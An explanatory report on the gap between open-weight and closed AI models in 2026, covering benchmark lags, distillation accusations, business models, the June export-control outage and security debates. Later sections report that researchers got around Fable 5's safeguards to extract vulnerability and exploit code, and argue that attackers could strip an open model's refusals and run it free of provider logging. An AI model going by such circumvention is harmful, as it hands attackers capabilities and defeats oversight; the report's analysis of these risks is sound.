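The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently tested the same model from Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, and published its findings in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's results on narrow tasks. Its overall abilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

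To combine results from different tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It assigns every model i an ability θᵢ and every task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. It reports ability on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that one model solves half the time, a model 400 points stronger would succeed about 91% of the time.

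The individual scores show that a four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks, and earn credit for each stage they reach. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earned 57%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both appeared in April, two months before GLM-5.2. CAISI ran these tests with the closed developers' external filters switched off, so an ordinary customer could get less from the closed models than their scores suggest.

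The next release narrowed that difference. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model on a cyber-only version of Epoch's index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models of October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points means little. But the ranking fits *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own.

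The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The token budget made a large difference. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a person about three hours, and with ten million it could handle tasks that take more than ten hours.

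### Why the figures differ

Researchers estimated GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models in several ways within weeks of its release, and the estimates varied with the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's public tracker that uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, gives the shortest estimate.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it resembled | Lag at release |
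|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Combined cyber tests (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined general tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The type of ability tested explains only some of this variation, since the shortest estimate and one of the longest both come from general tests. The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Developers can train models on problems that resemble a public test, or accidentally include its questions in the training data, but they cannot prepare as closely for a private one.

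CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private programming test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. The two tests demand different skills, so the private test's secrecy may not fully explain why the gap was wider there.

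*How far behind are open models?* (2026), a broader comparison published on the forum LessWrong, supports the same conclusion. It covers eight private and nine public benchmarks and sets score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones.

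That result has weaknesses, some of which would exaggerate the lag. Several of the "private" tests were partly exposed to closed developers, which may have raised the closed models' scores. To protect their questions, evaluators also often run open models through outside hosts, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 made most decisions about which data points to accept, though the researchers overruled some. Even so, Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and says its own four-month estimate is probably too low for that reason.

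Another part of the spread comes from measuring the lag at different dates. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 counts back from October to the release of comparable closed models, but Zhipu had published GLM-5.3 in August. Measured at its release, the same scores imply a lag of roughly four to five months. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 is already a lag at release. The two results are therefore closer than they look, and they are not evidence that open models fell further behind on cyber tasks over the summer.

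### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object to plotting the lag as a single line over several years. They argue that each benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day, that developers then work to raise their scores, and that the test no longer distinguishes models once nearly all of them do well. On one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems in CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so anyone relying on that test would conclude that the lag had almost vanished. Conversely, yaroslavvb notes that models from 2023 score so low on an index built from today's hard tests that their order is mostly noise.

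SemiAnalysis measures each era with its own tests and finds that open models have caught up faster each time. *How far behind are open models?* reports the opposite trend, with the gap smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and growing afterwards. Epoch's average gap was three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. AISI's figures for the gap in cyber capabilities fell.

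These trends partly measure different things. SemiAnalysis timed how long open developers took to match the first closed model of each era, while Epoch compared open models with the frontier as it advanced. The fall in the lag that AISI reported is more persuasive than most because one institution tested the models in both periods, but it concerns only cyber ability, and the 2025 results were internal. For general ability, the evidence that open models lag by a few months is stronger than the evidence that the lag is growing or shrinking.

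The gap may also widen again if a closed lab jumps ahead, which SemiAnalysis found had happened at the start of each era. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within months, but open models may not catch up as quickly after the next jump.

### Models that closed developers keep private

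All of these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes available to test. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The gap between the best closed model in existence and the best open one is therefore larger than the published lag.

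How much the lag matters for security depends on who can use the private model. A model that only its developer can run gives outside defenders no time to prepare, however far ahead it is. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were widely available. A limited release like this gives defenders more time with an ability that most attackers lack, even if the measured lag stays the same.

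### What keeps the lag short

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading closed labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To stay within a few months of the frontier, developers with less computing power have to get more out of each unit of it.

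One way for smaller labs to keep up with richer ones is to invent better methods. DeepSeek has done so, and a shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. But the richer labs also have excellent researchers and can run many more experiments, so Epoch doubts that smaller labs innovate faster overall.

Copying a method is quicker than discovering it. Developers can read published research, hire people from a competitor, or work out a method from what a new product does. Sometimes the most useful information is that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs produced reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less computing power. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with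 it, while the leader kept improving. Leaders can also learn from what open developers publish.

A developer with a strong base model can improve it faster through further training, without repeating the most expensive stage. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had a shorter lag behind closed models at release than Kimi K3, the model it was built on. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress in AI now comes after a model's first release, from additional training or from giving the model more time to work on each answer. Longpre thinks this is why the gap is shrinking.

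A developer can start from another company's base model. The AI Proem newsletter's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays a secondhand explanation that DeepSeek publishes a base model near the frontier and other Chinese labs close the remaining gap with further training. This is probably too simple for companies such as Moonshot, which now publish very large models of their own. But it describes an advantage that closed labs don't get from one another, since they don't share their weights.

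### Distillation

The most disputed explanation is distillation, which means training a student model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The student skips much of the expensive trial and error that the stronger model needed to learn to solve those problems.

Epoch AI collected evidence on how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. After training on R1's outputs, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. This training can transfer much of the stronger model's ability, but not all of it to a much smaller model.

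Distillation also needs surprisingly little data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can make a lab's computing power go several times further across a broad range of abilities, but doubts that this can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. A developer that wants strong reasoning usually still has to run large-scale training in which the model learns from its own attempts.

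In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much stronger claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale and to how the companies obtained access.

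According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many providers so that none would notice the pattern. They used grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' ban on users in certain countries. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked them. Among other things, they tried to obtain the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone because it shows how the model reached the answer.

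China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms. The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two governments, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

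The reply defends distillation in general, which the agencies had not disputed, and does not address the intermediaries or the shared accounts. However, the number of tokens does not establish the agencies' claim that distillation forms the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Billions of tokens are enough to improve a model noticeably, by Epoch's figures, but the volume of data a company collected does not show how much of its model's ability came from that data.

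The investment firm Sequoia Capital takes a position between the two. It credits Chinese labs with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models, and thinks distillation mainly shortens the last and most expensive stretch to the frontier. On this view, distillation accounts for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability but a larger share of its advantage over American open models. This is compatible with both Epoch's estimate and Ergo's longer lag, although Ergo is a single model and Amazon may have trailed for other reasons.

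If distillation were the main cause, restricting access to a closed model should delay the models that imitate it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview partly tests this, because it made the model's answers hard to collect. GLM-5.3 still came within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. But developers could have distilled GPT-5.5 instead. It scored almost as high as Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had been selling access to it since April.

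## Why companies publish their weights

Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that publishes the weights lets its competitors use the result for free. Most companies that do this have a commercial reason. Some sell another product that people buy more of when models are cheap. Others are newcomers that need users and a reputation. OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models, published weights partly to keep its customers from turning to other providers.

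### Selling what people use with a model

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company that sells chips or rents out computers can therefore gain from cheap models even if it earns nothing from the models themselves.

When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained why in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's model, because Apple's rules for iPhone apps had long limited what Meta could build. He expected Llama to improve if many companies used it, since they would write tools for it and chipmakers would tune their hardware to it. Meta had already published its data-centre designs, and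 he wrote that the company saved billions of dollars when suppliers standardised on them.

Nvidia benefits more directly because it sells chips, and every copy of a model has to run on one. Some of its largest customers, including Amazon and Google, also design their own AI chips. Businesses that run downloaded models give Nvidia a wider range of buyers. The company publishes the Nemotron family of models, and in March 2026 it formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral AI and other developers to build open models.

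But an open model does not guarantee Nvidia a sale. Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong as Z.ai, serves models from a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). If developers tune the best open models to Chinese hardware, those cheap models could help Nvidia's competitors. That gives Nvidia a reason to support open models designed around its own chips.

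Amazon, which rents out computers through its cloud business, said it published Ergo for customers who wanted more control over their model. Many of those customers will still rent Amazon's computers to run and fine-tune it. Amazon's cloud also offers Claude, so the company can earn money from customers who prefer a closed model. Ergo can be useful to Amazon without being the best model, as long as it brings in customers who pay for computing.

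### Meta's changes of course

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Llama gave Meta influence over what outside developers built, but competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. In 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a reorganised AI division. Fortune (2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to that deal. Zuckerberg hinted at the change in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

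The new division's first major model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026. Meta kept it closed and planned a private preview for selected partners, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*.

Four months later Meta changed direction again. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics chip. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Glimmer carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta had trained Glimmer by distilling the larger, closed Muse Spark. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that it would do so within weeks.

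Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an essay, "The Future is for Everyone", arguing that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes his complaint that most other labs build AI for institutions, and that institutions would gain power over individuals if those labs led.

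He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world. He thought restricting foreign models would not achieve that, so he asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers. He considered hostility to distillation one of these obstacles and defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta has a commercial interest in that principle because it would let the company learn from the outputs of competitors' stronger models.

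Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called the company's AI strategy "struggling". The timing supports this reading, since Meta closed its models while spending heavily to catch the leaders and returned to open weights when it still had not caught them. Zuckerberg may believe what he wrote in the essay, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April despite those beliefs.

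The 2024 reasoning also fits Meta less well now that the company sells access to models. In October it was charging as much for a newer model, Muse Wonder, as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Each model Meta publishes could now take some sales from the ones it charges for.

### How publishing helps a newcomer

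Publishing R1 in January 2025 brought DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with few customers outside China, more attention than it could have bought with advertising. It released the weights under a permissive licence and charged $2.19 per million output tokens for hosted access, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Within days, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors questioned whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

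The attention took longer to turn into serious business. R1 was much less useful for paid work than the open models of 2026, though Cloutier and colleagues surely exaggerate when they claim that nobody did any economically valuable work with it. But DeepSeek's usage kept growing. In August 2026 the company received more requests than any other developer on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. Mozilla reports that Google had held first place for 51 weeks.

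That month DeepSeek also raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla describes this as the first increase in an open model's list price. DeepSeek had won users with low prices and open weights, then tested how much they would pay. OpenRouter's figures overstate DeepSeek's position in the overall market because they leave out customers who buy directly from a developer.

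Publishing weights can also earn the trust of customers whom a low price alone would not persuade. A European bank may refuse to send its documents to servers in China, but it can run DeepSeek's model on its own machines or rent it from a host it already uses. Outside researchers can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing also helped the company attract staff, because researchers like to see others build on their work. He thought that secrecy offered only temporary protection and that the company's lasting advantage was its staff.

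Zhipu makes a more openly commercial case. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) argues that a model needs the wide distribution of an open release to get feedback from real tasks. But someone who runs a private copy sends Zhipu no feedback, so the argument depends on free downloads leading people to the company's paid service, where it can see how they use the model. That service had more than 7.4 million users after growing 144% in the first eight months of 2026, but the figures don't show how many came because the weights were open.

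Moonshot AI drew attention by promising to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even before it published them. Willison (2026) reviewed the model on its first day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, when it was available only through Moonshot's service. He noted that no previous model with open or promised weights had scored so well against frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

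### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

OpenAI had more users than any of these companies, and it stood to lose some of them. Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, after delaying the release for safety tests.

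Before launching gpt-oss, OpenAI told reporters that most of its business customers were already using open models. It had no competitive open model of its own, so those customers were getting used to other companies' technology. With gpt-oss, they could also use OpenAI's models for private or low-cost work, and move to its closed models for harder tasks. Altman also presented the release as a chance for the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. This argument was political as well as commercial, and he made it when the strongest open models came from China.

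OpenAI gave up little by releasing the gpt-oss models. It rated the larger one close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, and launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days after the release. The open models therefore competed mainly with those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. A closed lab can repeat this as long as its best closed model stays well ahead of the models it releases openly.

### How publishers earn money

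Zhipu's accounts show in unusual detail how a publisher of leading open models earns money. The company mainly sells hosted access, charging by the token. The table gives its results for the first half of each year, in millions of yuan.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 29 | 825 |
| Installation on customers' own machines | 162 | 129 |
| Total revenue | 191 | 954 |
| Gross profit, after the direct cost of sales | 95 | 252 |
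| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Loss | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752 | 1,964 |

Zhipu's revenue rose fivefold to about $142 million, and 86.5% of it came from hosted access. Its older business of installing models on customers' own machines shrank. Most of Zhipu's customers therefore pay to use models they could have downloaded for free, because they would rather not run the machines themselves.

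The company also sells subscriptions to programmers. In June, a subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026). Zhipu has since raised its subscription prices.

None of this comes close to paying for research. Zhipu spent 2.2 yuan on research and development for every yuan of revenue. Its total loss narrowed, but its adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, widened by 12%. Sales accelerated over the summer. According to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), managers put the annual rate of hosted revenue at $1.6 billion by the end of August. That figure is August's sales multiplied by twelve, so it is weak evidence of a full year's revenue. It implies about $133 million in August, almost as much as the company's entire revenue in the first half of the year.

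Zhipu's share price has changed far more than its losses have. The company listed in January at HK$116.20 a share. The price briefly reached HK$2,980 on 22 June and had fallen to HK$1,195 by 31 August, which valued the company at about HK$556 billion ($71 billion). Analysts cited in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* expected revenue of 5 billion yuan for 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028. The August valuation was therefore about 95 times the expected 2026 revenue.

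Zhipu can cover its losses by selling new shares while investors value it so highly. A release that excites them can therefore pay off even if it brings in few customers at first. But investors do not reward every release. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, its shares closed down 3.6%, KrASIA reported.

### How rival hosts can undercut them

Rival hosts such as Fireworks pay for chips and electricity but nothing for training the published models they sell.

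Zhipu's gross margin on hosted access was 24.6%, so it spent 75.4 yuan of every 100 yuan in sales on providing the service. A host with the same running costs could charge 80 yuan for the same work and still make a small profit. If Zhipu matched that price, it would have less than 5 yuan left for research, instead of nearly 25.

Publishers can defend themselves in several ways:

- **Delay.** Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before anyone else could host it. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, although it gave security checks as the reason.
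- **Licence terms.** Kimi K3's licence lets Moonshot negotiate a separate agreement with hosts above its $20 million threshold. Llama's licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which keeps Meta's largest competitors from using the models freely. DeepSeek's permissive licences leave hosts free to keep all they earn.
- **Lower running costs.** The developer knows its model best and can design the software that serves it. Zhipu says it cut its cost per token by 80% in the first eight months of 2026.
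- **Frequent new models.** Zhipu released six versions of GLM in about 11 months. By the time a rival host has tuned its machines for one version, many customers may want the next.

A shortage of chips has probably also helped. Zhipu's average price for hosted access roughly doubled during 2026, while the number of tokens it processed rose more than fortyfold. DeepSeek raised its prices too. If rival hosts had plenty of spare hardware, they could have attracted these customers by charging less. Part of the rise in Zhipu's average may also come from customers choosing newer, more expensive models. However, Mo and Baptista report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices that summer. If chips become plentiful, publishers may find it much harder to charge more than the cost of running a model.

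### What a month's use costs

Suppose a software company sends a model 1 billion tokens in a month and receives 200 million tokens in reply. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The input costs 1,000 × $2 = $2,000 and the output costs 200 × $10 = $2,000, for a total of $4,000. A closed model at twice the price, such as Claude Opus 5.5, would cost $8,000. The table uses the list prices Willison gave in October.

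| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $4,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | $2 | $10 | $4,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, faster version | $4 | $20 | $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4 | $20 | $8,000 |

Open-weight models are not always cheaper, since OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.1 Sol as Moonshot did for Kimi. List prices also don't reflect how many tokens a model needs. If Kimi used twice as many tokens as Opus for the same work, they would cost the same.

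Moonshot also discounts input that its system has recently processed, charging only $0.20 per million tokens. This can lower the bill for a coding agent, which sends much of the same text again at every step. If the discount applied to 80% of the company's input, the input would cost $560 instead of $2,000, and the whole bill would fall to $2,560.

Running a private copy would cost far more at this volume. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $44,000 a month, eleven times as much as the hosted service. Storing the weights in 4 bits would halve the number of chips, but the private copy would still cost more than five times as much. A private copy of a model this large makes sense only for a company with much more traffic or a strong reason to keep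 its data to itself.

### What customers want from open models

Price attracts customers, especially when the difference is large. In June 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for its new and much stronger Claude Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). A business that needs to sort a million emails has little reason to pay fourteen times as much per token for ability it won't use.

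Many developers use both open and closed models. In a 2026 survey that Mozilla conducted with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models reached finished products less often than closed ones. Asked about difficulties with open models, 27% of developers named the cost of hardware and 23% the complexity of running the models, but only 17% said the models were not good enough.

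Privacy concerns can favor either open or closed models. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this policy hurts the company with its customers. Someone who runs an open model can choose to keep no data. But they must secure the system themselves, whereas closed developers usually include the certifications that hospitals and large companies require. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or legal compliance as a difficulty with open models.

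Other customers need a model that no large company would make for them. Mozilla mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. These users need to adapt a model or run it offline, so a cheaper hosted service would not help them.

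### The June 2026 order against foreign access

Another reason to want a copy of the weights is that a hosted model can become unavailable, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026 because of a government order.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

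Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. This is the company's own account, and it had a great deal to lose in the dispute. If the account is right, though, the order took a model with safeguards off the market while an alternative without them remained available.

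Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) confirmed in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The outage lasted less than three weeks, but foreign customers had learned that a US government decision could cut them off without warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that no government had ever ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to consider non-US models, including open Chinese ones. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes politicians from several European parties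 calling for the continent to control its own AI.

American companies were worried too. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said they were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 that same weekend and took advantage of the timing, writing on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday. Investors were reacting both to a strong new model and to a competitor's misfortune, and it is impossible to tell from the price alone which mattered more.

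Few customers seem to have abandoned Anthropic over the order. Its revenue kept growing fast in the quarter that began the day Fable 5 came back. This fits Stamos's description of backup contracts, and Mozilla's finding that half of developers use both open and closed models, better than it fits a mass switch to open models. Some of those looking for an alternative did not want open weights. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company with closed models, for help with its cyber defences.

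Open weights also give customers only partial protection. A business can keep its copy of a model indefinitely, but it still depends on the publisher for new versions.

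## Three views of what open weights do to security

A private copy of the weights protects both businesses and attackers from losing access to the model. Some people think open weights raise security risk overall, and others think they lower it. A third group judges each release by how much it adds to what attackers can already do.

The argument intensified in July 2026 amid reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 organisations defended open weights in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who disputed some of the letter's claims about security but also opposed a ban. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

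### The case that open weights raise risk

AISI, a government body that doesn't sell models, stresses that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up its ways of detecting and stopping misuse. A model with dangerous abilities therefore becomes a lasting risk. AISI also lists benefits of open weights, which have supported some of its own safety research.

Publishing a model's weights also lowers the skill needed to misuse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. An ordinary user may not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but once a single professional team removes them and shares the altered version, anyone with the hardware can run it. The framework therefore recommends treating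 an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. This is a notable concession from Zhipu, which helped write the framework and publishes some of the strongest open-weight models.

Amodei considers open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He worries about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and doubts that giving everyone the same abilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. The argument is weaker for software, because a programmer can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of learning about it, though getting everyone to install the fix takes longer.

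He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. He also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He thinks a ban on use by American companies would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and hostile states would ignore it.

Anthropic sells closed models, so free alternatives threaten its income. Amodei denies that he wants to protect the company from competition, and his opposition to a ban supports that denial. But restricting chips and distillation would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, whatever his reasons. Even a testing rule that applied to everyone could be harder on open developers, who would have to change the model itself if it failed, while a closed developer could add a filter and try again. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI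 Behind the Frontier* argues more broadly that the law puts open developers at a disadvantage because they have no control over their models after release.

Open weights also limit how long closed labs can keep dangerous abilities from attackers. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in August 2026 that the company had begun giving its models' cyber abilities only to defenders it trusted. Other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected the next one to make the threat considerably worse, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that he linked to the launch page of Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

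Until an open model catches up, trusted defenders can search for software flaws, as Fasano and colleagues reported that those with early access to Mythos Preview did. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and the users install it.

Brockman is fairly optimistic about the long run. He thinks AI could eventually favour defenders, since models are learning to write very secure code and can help prove mathematically that a program is secure. He is more worried about the coming months, when attackers will be able to search old software for flaws that its owners have not yet fixed. This warning is also good for OpenAI's business, because Brockman then recommends its security products, though he adds that competitors' products would also work.

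### Monitoring as a deterrent

Joshua Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written about a week after Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, gives a different reason to fear open weights. Saxe argued that hosted models had deterred attackers mainly because their providers logged everything. An attacker could set up fake accounts and find wording that got past a model's refusals, but if anyone later discovered the attack, defenders could use the logs to learn the attacker's methods, aims and targets. Saxe believes this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months.

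In his view, GLM-5.2 removed the risk because it was the first open-weight model that many people considered good enough for long tasks with little supervision. He thinks an attacker could easily fine-tune it to accept any request and then run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

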